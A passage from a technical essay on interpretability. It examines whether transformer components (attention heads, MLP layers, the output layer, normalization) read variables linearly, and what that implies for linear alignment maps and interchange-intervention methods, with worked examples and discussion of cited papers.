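But a product of two linear readouts need not be linear. When a position attends to itself, the query and the key come from the same state, and the score can multiply two of its coordinates. With x = (e₁, e₁e₂), let the query read the first coordinate and the key the second. Since e₁ is ±1,

x₁x₂ = e₁ · e₁e₂ = e₂

Suppose the head can attend to only one other place, a reference token with a score of 0, and the head's weights multiply the product by 4. The softmax then gives the position itself a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−4e₂)), which is 0.98 when e₂ is +1 and 0.02 when it is −1. If the head's value is 1 at this position and 0 at the reference token, every later component can read e₂ linearly from the head's output. A single attention head can therefore decode a variable that no weighted sum of the state recovers.

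Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved the more general result that one attention head can implement one MLP neuron. Their construction uses the activation function SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns a into a/(1 + e^(−a)). The head gives its own position a score of 0 and an added "bias token" a score of −a, then takes a as the value at its own position. This requires a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and the bias token. It also requires one head per neuron, and an attention layer has far fewer heads than an MLP layer has neurons. Trained heads may rarely do anything like this, but the architecture does not confine attention to linearly readable variables.

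The softmax also makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition does not directly explain this competition between positions. An attentional probe, which has the same form as the query-key score, would match attention better than a linear probe would.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λ⁻¹)ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves every attention score unchanged. The network computes the same function, but the angles between key vectors can change. Ordinary DAS, which searches only over rotations, relies on angles because it leaves alone whatever is perpendicular to the variable's subspace. Its results on queries or keys can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A search over all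 invertible matrices avoids this problem. The change to W_Q and W_K cancels out within the head, so it does not affect the residual stream.

### The output layer

The output layer comes closest to what the readout argument requires. If u is the normalized final state and w_a and w_b are the rows of W_U for tokens a and b, then

log [P(a)/P(b)] = (w_a − w_b) · u

The log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear in u. If a variable affects the output only through such a comparison, it must be linearly readable from the final state to the extent that it affects the comparison. The remaining exception is the final normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 that write mostly to directions W_U barely reads, yet change the output by altering the normalization's scale.

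Variables that group several tokens together are another matter. Suppose that the final state is again (e₁, e₁e₂) and that four tokens have these rows in W_U:

| Token | Row of W_U | State that favours it | e₂ in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | +1 |
| B | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| C | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| D | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

In the state (1, 1), the four logits are 6, −6, 0 and 0, so A has a probability of about 99.5%. Each of the other states gives its own token the same probability. The probability that the next token is A or B therefore tracks e₂ almost perfectly, although no weighted sum of the state does. A variable such as "the next word is French" also groups many tokens, so it can affect the output without being linearly readable, even in the last layer.

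### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) use linear readout to try to prove that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. They argue that any feature a transformer communicates through W_OV or W_U, which they call "linear interfaces", must occupy a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts.

A context c is a sequence of tokens together with a position of interest, and h(c) is the hidden state there. A semantic feature f assigns a value to every context. For an interface W, the feature is "communicable" if it meets two conditions:

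1. At least two different contexts have the same value of f.
2. For some vector φ and some function g, φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) in every context.

According to the theorem, every communicable feature f has a context-independent subspace S_f that contains the "f-relevant" part of h(c) whenever c expresses f.

To prove this, let w_f = Wᵀφ. The second condition becomes w_f · h(c) = g(f(c)), so the states of two contexts with the same feature value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w_f. We split each state into h(c) = h_f(c) + η(c), where η(c) is perpendicular to w_f, and define S_f as the span of all the vectors h_f(c).

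This assumes what a defence of linear alignment maps would have to show. Under the second condition, a weighted sum of the state already recovers g(f(c)), and the theorem derives a linear structure from that. It is true that if a linear path delivers a variable in linearly decodable form, the variable was already linearly readable. But the proof doesn't show that the variables a network uses are communicable. The e₂ that a head carries to an MLP layer, for example, is used but fails the condition. Saurez and colleagues themselves say that features operating through query-key routing may not show the same invariance.

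The definition is also too loose as written, because g can give the same output for every value of f. If φ = 0 and g = 0, the second condition holds for any feature, and we learn nothing about that feature from the theorem. Requiring g to give different outputs for different values would fix this, but the condition would then explicitly require a single weighted sum to distinguish all the values.

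The split in the proof is also not unique, although the paper says it is. Setting h_f(c) = h(c) and η(c) = 0 satisfies every requirement, and S_f may then be the whole stream. Choosing h_f(c) parallel to w_f makes S_f one-dimensional, but only because of that choice.

Even then, the line along w_f is where a reader looks for the feature, which may differ from the direction in which the feature enters the state. Suppose two variables form the state

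x = v₁(1, 0) + v₂(1, 1)

Suppose a state (x₁, x₂) encodes two variables, v₁ = x₁ − x₂ and v₂ = x₂. The readout vector for v₁ is (1, −1), but changing v₁ alone moves the state along (1, 0), its represented direction. Adding (1, −1) to the state raises v₁ by 2 and also lowers v₂ by 1. Yao and colleagues prove that, without further structure such as an inner product, no rule can convert readout vectors into represented directions consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. A researcher therefore cannot work out how to intervene from a theorem about readouts alone.

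Saurez and colleagues also argue that a token's own hidden state gives the direction of its feature, so the state for "France" should match the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this by classifying such descriptions with directions taken from the class names, without any training. The best single attention head in LLaMA3-8B scored 84% on six classes of animal and 52% on six emotions. The best heads in GPT-2 small scored 25% and 17%, where guessing gives about 17%. GPT-2 small has the same linear interfaces, so the architecture alone can't explain LLaMA3-8B's better results. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain GPT-2 small's failure on emotions either, because classifying by its output probabilities gave the right emotion about half the time.

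The paper also makes an argument that does more than restate the definition. A model may have 50,000 tokens and only 4,000 dimensions, so the rows of W_U have to share directions. If each context involves only a few features, tokens can share directions for common attributes, such as being a mammal, with little interference. This makes it plausible that the last layer has reusable feature directions. But the argument compares sharing only with giving every token its own direction, and it does not show that every useful grouping of tokens has a direction. For example, tokens A to D above share two dimensions efficiently, but the grouping of A with B has no direction.

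### Replacing the linear output layer

In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues tested the effect of the reader more directly. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide a by b modulo 97, which means finding the number c for which b · c and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. They replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP, and also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states without letting the probe's training affect the network. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while the linear probe reached only about 20%.

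Some random seeds led to a different solution, known as Fourier structure, in which the network arranges numbers around a circle. In exactly those runs, the linear probe succeeded too. Such a code is linearly readable even though a circle is curved. If the state is (cos θ, sin θ) and answer c belongs at angle θ_c, a linear layer can give c the logit

cos θ_c · cos θ + sin θ_c · sin θ = cos(θ − θ_c)

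which is highest for the correct answer. With 97 answers on one circle, neighbouring logits differ very little, but using several circles with different frequencies can widen the gaps.

The experiment supports the argument for linear readers. By definition, an ordinary output layer could not have reached 95% on states where the best linear readout reached only 20%, because the layer's own weights would have been a better linear readout. The experiment also shows that constraining the output layer to be linear matters in practice, since without this constraint some runs learned codes that a linear layer could not read well.

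The same result weakens the argument when MLPs read the state. Every state in an ordinary transformer except the last has at least one MLP layer after it, and the experiment shows that a network trained with a nonlinear reader may encode the answer nonlinearly. The Fourier runs also show that training can produce a linearly readable code when no linear reader requires one, so finding linear structure is weak evidence about what caused it.

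The experiment was small and covered one task. Only the MLP head read the final state, whereas many components read a middle layer's state and use different information from it. The probe's 20% is also far above the 1% or so expected from guessing, so the state was partly linearly readable. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) found a related gap in one of the networks it studied, which model atoms. Linear probes recovered geometric information with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.100, compared with 0.439 for MLP probes. The paper attributes this to the network's architecture, which multiplies features together. However, an MLP probe may do some of the computing itself, so the difference does not prove that the network reads the information nonlinearly.

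### Theories that cover only the last layer

Two theories often cited for the linear representation hypothesis start from the same linear output layer. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, represent a model as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector for the context just before the output layer and γ(y) is the output vector for token y. They consider binary concepts, such as male or female, that one can read off the next token. A concept has an "unembedding representation" γ̄ if differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") all point in the same direction.

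Given that definition, linear measurement follows in a line. For a pair of tokens y₁ and y₀ that differ only in the concept,

log [P(y₁ | x)/P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = α λ(x) · γ̄

with α a positive number that depends on the pair. The parallel differences are a premise here, and Park and colleagues look for them empirically in LLaMA-2. In the four-token example the premise fails, since going from C to A changes the output vector by (0, 6), and going from D to B changes it by (0, −6).

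They also define a vector λ̄ for intervention. Adding it to λ(x) makes the target concept more likely without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. This is much closer than a readout to what an alignment map needs. But γ̄ and λ̄ generally differ, and a rotation that assigns one dimension to a variable has to read and write along the same vector. A general invertible matrix can read with one of its rows and write with a column of its inverse, so it can separate the variables exactly in the example with x = v₁(1, 0) + v₂(1, 1), which no rotation can do. Park and colleagues make the two vectors coincide by changing coordinates, using an inner product under which independent concepts are perpendicular. Their theory is therefore a better argument for linear maps in general than for the rotations that DAS normally uses.

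Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why the differences would be parallel in the first place. They assume that a set of binary concepts generates the text, and they give each context d and each combination of concepts c a freely adjustable vector, f(d) and g(c). The model's probabilities are a softmax of f(d) · g(c). Write Δ_c for the change in g(c) when one chosen concept switches from 0 to 1. The log-odds of that switch are then f(d) · Δ_c. If the model has learned that these log-odds are the same constant for every c, in all contexts that leave the concept open, then

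f(d) · (Δ_c − Δ_c′) = 0

for any two combinations c and c′. The differences Δ_c must therefore agree in every direction that those context vectors span.

The condition on the log-odds holds when the concepts are independent, but it is a strong assumption for real language. A second theorem drops this condition and considers gradient descent on a simplified part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. Each Δ_c must separate the same two context vectors, one with the concept on and one with it off. Gradient descent pushes every Δ_c toward the same maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the largest gap between the two cases. Simulations with randomly generated concept structures also produced linear representations.

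Two accounts of linear structure conflict less than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it does not depend on the choice of architecture, while Saurez and colleagues present their modular division experiment as a test of a rival explanation, that linear readers cause it. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues apply to any network that produces the context vector, but they assume that a softmax of inner products reads it. An MLP head does not satisfy that assumption, so a nonlinear code in its input does not contradict the theorems.

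Neither theory covers earlier layers, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out. The log-odds are linear in F(h), where F stands for all the layers between a middle state h and the output layer, but F is nonlinear, so the log-odds need not be linear in h. The theories also leave out many concepts that interpretability researchers care about. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of truthfulness, which does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens.

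### Stronger linear structure in middle layers

The survey finds that studies consistently report weaker linear structure at the end of the network than in earlier layers. One might expect the reverse if linear output layers were the main cause of that structure. Linear probes and steering vectors for sentiment tend to work best in the middle layers and then get worse. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Studies that found nonlinear representations most often found them in the last layer. The survey lists the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

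Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Layer by Layer*. They compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks that use hidden states as text embeddings, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but keep most of the useful information, while the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. This explains why middle layers contain better information for such tasks, but not why that information would be linearly readable.

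Part of the puzzle may come from assuming that the last-layer theories apply to more variables than they do. The output layer needs the log-odds of next tokens in linear form, but it doesn't need a linear code for sentiment or truthfulness once earlier layers have used those variables to adjust the prediction. A variable can therefore become harder to read near the last layer without contradicting either theory.

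*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows a small-scale version of this change in transformers trained on the movements of walkers on a grid. A linear readout recovered features of the walker's position and elapsed time after the attention layer, but less well after the MLP layer. Another quantity, which the paper calls the effective field, was almost perfectly linearly decodable after the MLP layer.

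The readout argument does not easily explain the middle-layer findings, because the best evidence of linear structure comes from states that MLPs go on to read. Something other than the output layer must favour linear codes there. One possible reason is that a linear code saves computation when many later components read the same variable. Attention heads that average over positions also preserve a variable more reliably if its code is linear. If these reasons are right, a variable should be easiest to read linearly just before the components that use it most, and harder to read linearly after them. The studies in the survey mostly compare layers without identifying those components, so they cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

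## What an MLP layer can extract in one step

MLP layers read almost every state in a transformer, so an argument for linear maps in the middle of the network has to hold for them. The argument holds fairly well for a single neuron but poorly for a whole layer.

### From one neuron to a layer

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives the standard formula for a ReLU neuron, which we can write as

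n(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

A neuron's output never falls as the weighted sum w · x rises, so the neuron can only sort states by how far they lie along one direction. This is enough to compute some logical functions, such as AND. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) uses this neuron as the simplest way to compute AND. But no single neuron can compute whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, because no straight line separates the two equal states from the two unequal ones.

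An MLP layer can do this, and in a transformer it needs only one neuron. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let E = ab, which is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. The neuron ReLU(a + b) gives 2 if both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, which still holds a and b, so a later component can take the weighted sum

2 · ReLU(a + b) − a − b − 1

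This equals ab for all four inputs. The neuron itself does not track E, but once its output is added to the stream, E is linearly readable from the stream.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem says how far this goes. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any error ε above zero, some number N of ReLU neurons can achieve

|f(x) − c₀ − Σᵢ cᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

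for every x in the region, where i runs from 1 to N. The smooth activation function in GPT-2 has the same property.

Multiplication is a good example, because

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

and so the layer only has to square two weighted sums. It can approximate a square by a chain of K straight segments, using K neurons, since each neuron can change the slope at one point. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the segments have equal length, the product is off by at most 1/K². Twenty neurons, ten for each square, therefore keep the error to 0.01 or less.

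Some functions that look far from linear need just as few neurons. One example is the product of ten variables that are each +1 or −1, which shows whether an even or odd number of them are −1. When all combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the variables has any correlation with this product. But the product depends only on the sum of the ten variables, alternating between +1 and −1 as the sum goes from −10 to 10, and ten neurons can compute it exactly.

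However, the theorem sets no limit on N, and other functions require a very large N. A table with an arbitrary answer for every combination of 20 such variables has about a million entries, and the layer's weights would have to store all of them.

The function also has to be continuous. Suppose the possible states fill the square where x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1. One variable is true when x₁ > 0, and another is true when x₂ > 0. For each variable, a straight line separates the true states from the false ones, but with no gap between them. The output of a ReLU layer cannot jump between two states that are arbitrarily close together, so no layer, however wide, can compute the AND of these variables to within a small error.

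Hänni and colleagues make a stronger claim about this example, which is that after any MLP layer the AND isn't even linearly separable. That is wrong, because

min(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)

is positive exactly when both variables are true, and a ReLU layer can compute it. (The claim becomes correct if the second variable also counts as true when x₂ = 0.) Their practical point survives. If weighted sums recover two 0-or-1 variables to within ε, a single neuron recovers their AND to within 2ε. A separating line with no gap around it gives the next layer much less to work with.

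### Two networks with the same outputs

The difference between a neuron and a layer matters for alignment maps because a linear map can succeed when the network's use of the variable is nonlinear. Consider two networks that receive the state (a, b):

N₁ = |a + b| − 1

N₂ = (|a + b| − |a − b|)/2

N₁ uses two ReLU neurons and N₂ uses four. N₂ is the formula that recovered e₂ in the hierarchical equality example, and it is also the multiplication scheme above with two segments for each square. N₁ and N₂ both equal ab on all four inputs, and a positive output means "equal". The candidate algorithm computes E and outputs it, so after an interchange intervention on E, the network should always give the answer for the source input.

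Suppose we assign E to the single direction (1, 1). Swapping it takes a + b from the source and keeps a − b from the base, with these results:

| Base | Source | Required output | N₁ | N₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Equal | Different | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Different | Equal | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Different | Different | −1 | −1 | −1 |

N₁ has an IIA of 100% because it responds only to a + b. N₂ has an IIA of 50% because it gives no answer whenever the source and base differ in E. For example, with (1, −1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap creates the state (2, 0), which no input produces. N₁ outputs 1 for that state, but the two terms in N₂ cancel, so it gives no answer.

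A different direction can raise the score for N₂ but cannot make it perfect. At 30° from the first axis, 12 of the 16 interventions succeed, and no other direction does better. Allowing every invertible matrix instead of only rotations raises the best score to 14, but a perfect score is still impossible. Suppose the map reads along a vector w and writes along a vector r, with w · r = 1. (For a rotation, w and r are the same unit vector.) N₂ is positive exactly when the two coordinates of its state have the same sign. Now take a source that differs from the base only in b:

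- From the base (1, 1), the swap gives (1 − 2w₂r₁, 1 − 2w₂r₂), whose coordinates must have opposite signs.
- From the base (1, −1), it gives (1 + 2w₂r₁, −1 + 2w₂r₂), whose coordinates must have the same sign.

So 1 − 2w₂r₂ must have the opposite sign to both 1 − 2w₂r₁ and 1 + 2w₂r₁. Those two have the same sign and add up to 2, so both are positive. Then 1 − 2w₂r₂ is negative, which gives 2w₂r₂ > 1. The same reasoning for a source that differs only in a gives 2w₁r₁ > 1. But 2w₁r₁ + 2w₂r₂ = 2(w · r) = 2, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The only linear map that works for N₂ is the trivial one that assigns both dimensions to E and replaces the whole state.

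The nonlinear map (a, b) → (ab, b) works for both networks. It extends to an invertible map on the whole plane that flips the sign of the first coordinate wherever the second is negative. Replacing the base's first mapped coordinate with the source's and mapping back keeps the base's b and sets a so that ab matches the source. The result is always one of the four ordinary inputs, so every network that solves the task passes, however it works.

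Here the alignment map itself multiplies a and b, before the network has computed anything. Sutter and colleagues need maps of unlimited complexity to fit any algorithm to any network, but this map is a single conditional sign change, so only a very tight limit on complexity would exclude it.

N₁ shows that a linear map does not imply a linear read. It reads a + b linearly and then applies a V-shaped function to get E. The sum is 2 or −2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, so no threshold on it separates the two cases. The perfect IIA shows that the network's response depends on one direction of the state, but not that the position along that direction is a linear code for E. The product of ten variables is a more extreme example, since a network that computes it from their sum would also have an IIA of 100% along a single direction.

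Both networks also receive the same state, so the linear map works for one and fails for the other because of the layer that reads the state, not because of how the state encodes E. A high IIA with a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a variable is linearly readable. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that a linear map can even reach high IIA for a variable the network does not use.

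### Reading a variable and computing it

N₂ uses E even though E is not linearly readable from (a, b), which contradicts the claim that later components can use only linearly readable variables. Trained networks can do the same, as the experiment that replaced the output layer with an MLP showed. A map limited to linearly readable variables would miss E in the state that N₂ receives.

Someone who favours linear maps can reply that the layer reads a + b and a − b, which are weighted sums, and computes E from them rather than reading E from the state. On this view, E first exists in the layer's output, where it is linearly readable, so we should use an alignment map to find it there.

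*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) models each MLP layer as producing new features, each of which depends on some of the previous layer's features. In its simple example, the first layer computes ANDs of pairs of inputs and the second computes the OR of the results, so the network constructs the OR rather than finding it already in the input.

This reply is fairly strong. No layer adds information about the input, so if everything that a later layer could extract counted as present in a state, the final answer would be present in the prompt. Describing the network's algorithm requires identifying where each computation happens. The reply also correctly excludes the map (a, b) → (ab, b) on the grounds that it treats the state as already containing a product that the next layer has yet to compute.

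Mathematical results support treating storage and computation differently. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing M binary features takes on the order of log M dimensions. But suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs, depending on its weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, its width must be on the order of √(M log M).

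For a million features, and with constants omitted, these expressions give about 14 and 3,700. The second figure applies to a design that must cover every such list, and one particular list may take far fewer neurons. Still, having the flexibility to compute new features takes more neurons than having room to store them.

### Where the reply depends on a definition

The state and the layer do not determine whether the layer reads a variable or computes it. For example, two networks could have the same last layer, N₂. In the first, earlier layers compute a and b separately, and nothing represents E until N₂. In the second, an earlier layer computes E and b, then writes Eb and b to the stream. Since Eb = a, the state is again (a, b), so N₂ has the same input and output in both networks. In the second network, however, it seems natural to say that the stream stored E and that N₂ recovered it.

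If "read" means recovering a variable by a weighted sum, N₂ computes E in both networks. If it means recovering something an earlier layer worked out, N₂ computes E in the first network and reads it in the second. The reply depends on the first definition, which makes it true by stipulation that layers read only linearly readable variables. Elhage and colleagues recognise this freedom in choosing definitions when they write that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

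Their own example of nonlinear compression makes the first definition look strained. To pack two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 into one number, choose an integer Z and set

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, this gives t = 0.362. The first digit of t gives x to the nearest tenth below, and the remaining digits give y.

A network can approximate the jumps in this code with steep slopes. If one layer packed x and y with it and a later layer unpacked them, most people would say the network had stored and retrieved both numbers. Under the strict definition, however, the later layer computes y from t, even though an earlier layer already had y and the code was meant to preserve it.

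Elhage and colleagues would treat t as a linear feature and analyse the unpacking as an ordinary circuit, which is consistent with the reply. They also doubt that networks use such codes widely, because a network has to unpack the numbers before it can do much with them, and gradient descent may struggle to learn packing and unpacking steps that match. They estimate that the two steps take 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, and that the code starts to beat linear compression at Z = 3, or 36 neurons. These are reasons to expect such codes to be rare, but they don't affect what "read" should mean.

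*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) applies the strict definition experimentally by fitting a regularised linear map that predicts the residual stream at a later point from the stream at an earlier one. If the map predicts a feature well and passes causal tests, the network has carried that feature forward linearly. If the map fails, a later layer has synthesised the feature or recomputed it nonlinearly.

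The method is useful for finding where a variable becomes linearly readable, but we cannot use it to choose between the two definitions. In both versions of the network that ends in N₂, no linear map could predict E from (a, b), so the method would identify the last layer as the one that produced E.

The boundary is also unclear for a single neuron. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores both in one dimension as

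h = f₁ − f₂

The features are linearly represented, but the best weighted sum explains only half of each feature's variance (R² = 0.5), however rare the features are. Two ReLU neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), recover both features perfectly unless both are active, in which case h is 0 and they look absent. Each then has

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01.

Under the strict definition, the neuron ReLU(h) computes f₁ rather than reading it, because a weighted sum alone does badly. But sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding a network's features, also apply a nonlinearity after a linear map, and researchers normally describe the features they recover as ones the state already held. If we count this as reading, we have to explain why one ReLU is allowed and the four in N₂ are not. A limit of one neuron is still a choice, but it is at least easy to state, and it matches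 the sense in which linear readout was correct to begin with.

The reply also creates a problem for ordinary DAS. If E is absent from (a, b) because the layer has not yet computed it, it is absent for both N₁ and N₂. Yet DAS achieves perfect IIA for E with a rotation of the state that N₁ receives. Anyone who uses the reply to exclude nonlinear maps must therefore also reject some results from linear maps.

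Distinguishing reading from computing seems a sensible way to decide at which layer to place a variable. The distinction is less convincing as a claim about what a network can use, because N₂ uses the information about E in its input whether we call that reading or computing.

### Linear storage without linear readout

Even when a network stores every feature linearly, reading the features linearly can take many more dimensions than reading them by other means. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* measures this gap. Suppose there are m features, with values z₁ to z_m, of which at most k are nonzero on any input. The state is

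x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where each aᵢ is a fixed vector in d dimensions. How large must d be for some choice of vectors to make every feature recoverable on every such input?

If retrieval can be nonlinear, about k · log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly zero signal from few measurements. The retrieval method picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the state x. With suitable vectors aᵢ, this recovers the original values exactly.

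If retrieval has to be linear, each feature needs a readout vector bᵢ, and the estimate of its value is

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other features. Every active feature can disturb the readouts of the rest. For feature values between −1 and 1 and a fixed permitted error ε, the paper proves that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so the requirement grows roughly with the square of k.

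To prove the upper bound, we can store and read each feature with the same unit vector, choosing the vectors so that any two overlap by less than ε/k. At most k features are active, so their combined interference stays below ε. Random vectors with coordinates ±1/√d have overlaps no larger than about √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k and solving for d gives about k² log m / ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the readout vectors can differ from the storage vectors. If d is too small, the matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ has too low a rank to be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. The proof shows that some readout must then pick up at least 2k other features, each by more than ε/k. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when k features with same-sign contributions are active together.

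The table below evaluates the three expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms. It omits the constants, so only the way the values grow is meaningful, and they do not estimate the width a real network needs.

| Active features k | Nonlinear retrieval: k · log(m/k) | Linear retrieval, lower bound: (k²/log k) · log(m/k) | Linear retrieval, upper bound: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|
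| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 40 | 405 | 4,392 | 22,105 |

Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the requirement for nonlinear retrieval but triples or quadruples it for linear retrieval. The total number of features matters much less. With 20 active features, going from a million stored features to a billion raises the upper bound for linear retrieval only from 5,526 to 8,289. Linear readout can therefore work with a huge number of stored features, as long as few of them are active at once.

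These bounds apply to the worst combination of active features, and typical combinations are easier. With random vectors, the disturbances partly cancel, and their sum is usually around √(k/d) when the active features have value 1. For 20 active features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 0.16, so a readout with a threshold of 0.5 would be right about almost any given feature. But about one inactive feature in a thousand would still exceed the threshold, or roughly a thousand false readings among a million features. That error rate is low enough for a neuron that reads only one feature, but too high for a component that has to read all of them. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy can behave differently from the worst-case guarantee. A trained network only has to do well on the inputs it usually gets, so the gap between linear and nonlinear readout may be smaller in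 practice than the bounds suggest.

A feature can be linearly represented and linearly readable even if its storage and readout vectors point in very different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs such a code by adding one long vector to all the storage vectors and another, nearly perpendicular one to all the readout vectors. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, a feature's storage and readout vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1, while the storage vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. An alignment map that rotates the residual stream and assigns one dimension to a feature would do badly on this code, because it has to use the same vector for storage and readout. The paper also shows that if all the vectors have a length close to 1, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, so this problem cannot arise.

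### Why a bias and a ReLU barely help

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that, for features that are either 0 or 1, a neuron's bias and activation function do not close the gap between linear and nonlinear retrieval. Suppose that for each feature there is a neuron whose output is positive exactly when the feature is active. An increasing activation function preserves order, so the weighted sum inside the neuron must be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A threshold on the weighted sum would therefore detect the feature just as well. The paper proves that thresholds need on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions too.

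This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where ReLUs raised R² from 0.5 to 0.99. The neurons in that example fail when both features are active, so they don't meet the worst-case requirement if k is 2. If only one feature can be active at a time, a threshold of 0.5 on h identifies f₁ without a ReLU. The ReLU makes the recovered value more accurate by removing the −1 that h takes when f₂ is active.

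The result therefore applies to extracting each feature with one neuron. A transformer's MLP layer has a second matrix after its activation function, so it can combine many neurons to recover one feature, as N₂ does. That makes it a two-layer decoder in the paper's terms, and the paper leaves such decoders as an open problem. The next layer also has far too few neurons to give each feature its own. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so one layer could not read a million features one by one even if all were linearly readable. According to the paper, this suggests that layers do more than extract individual features.

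Hänni and colleagues describe how a layer could compute the AND of every pair of m features with fewer neurons than the simple design, which uses one per pair. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features sometimes make those neurons fire wrongly, but the average stays close to the correct value if few features are active. Every AND can then be read linearly from the layer's output, although no single neuron represents it.

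For a fixed number of active features and inputs that are not in superposition, the number of neurons grows only with a power of log m, but that power is high. Shi and colleagues calculate that the leading factor, (log₂ m)⁸, is about 25 billion when m is a million, so the theorem does not show that the design would save neurons in a layer of realistic size.

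## What layer normalization does to a linear read

The readout argument is about the normalized residual stream, but alignment maps usually act on the stream before normalization. Normalization is nonlinear, so a variable can be linearly readable before it but not after, or the reverse.

### The formulas and their place in the block

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that skips the mean:

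RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h/r(h),  r(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families all use RMSNorm. Models usually apply normalization before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the output layer, as in GPT-2, and this doesn't change the length of the stream itself.

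Most of either formula is harmless to the readout argument. Subtracting the mean is a linear projection, and γ and β only rescale and shift coordinates. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that all three can be folded into the neighbouring layers. If W′ is the input projection after folding, the component receives

W′h/s(h) + constant

where s(h) is σ for LayerNorm and r for RMSNorm. Only the division by s(h) is nonlinear. With RMSNorm and γ = 1, its effect on three states is as follows:

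| State h | r(h) | RMSNorm(h) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | (1.41, 0) |
| (3, 4) | 3.54 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| (6, 8) | 7.07 | (0.85, 1.13) |

The first two states have the same first coordinate, but a component that reads only that coordinate gets 1.41 from one and 0.85 from the other. The last two states differ by a factor of two and become identical. (LayerNorm is even more drastic on two coordinates, where it keeps only which of them is larger.)

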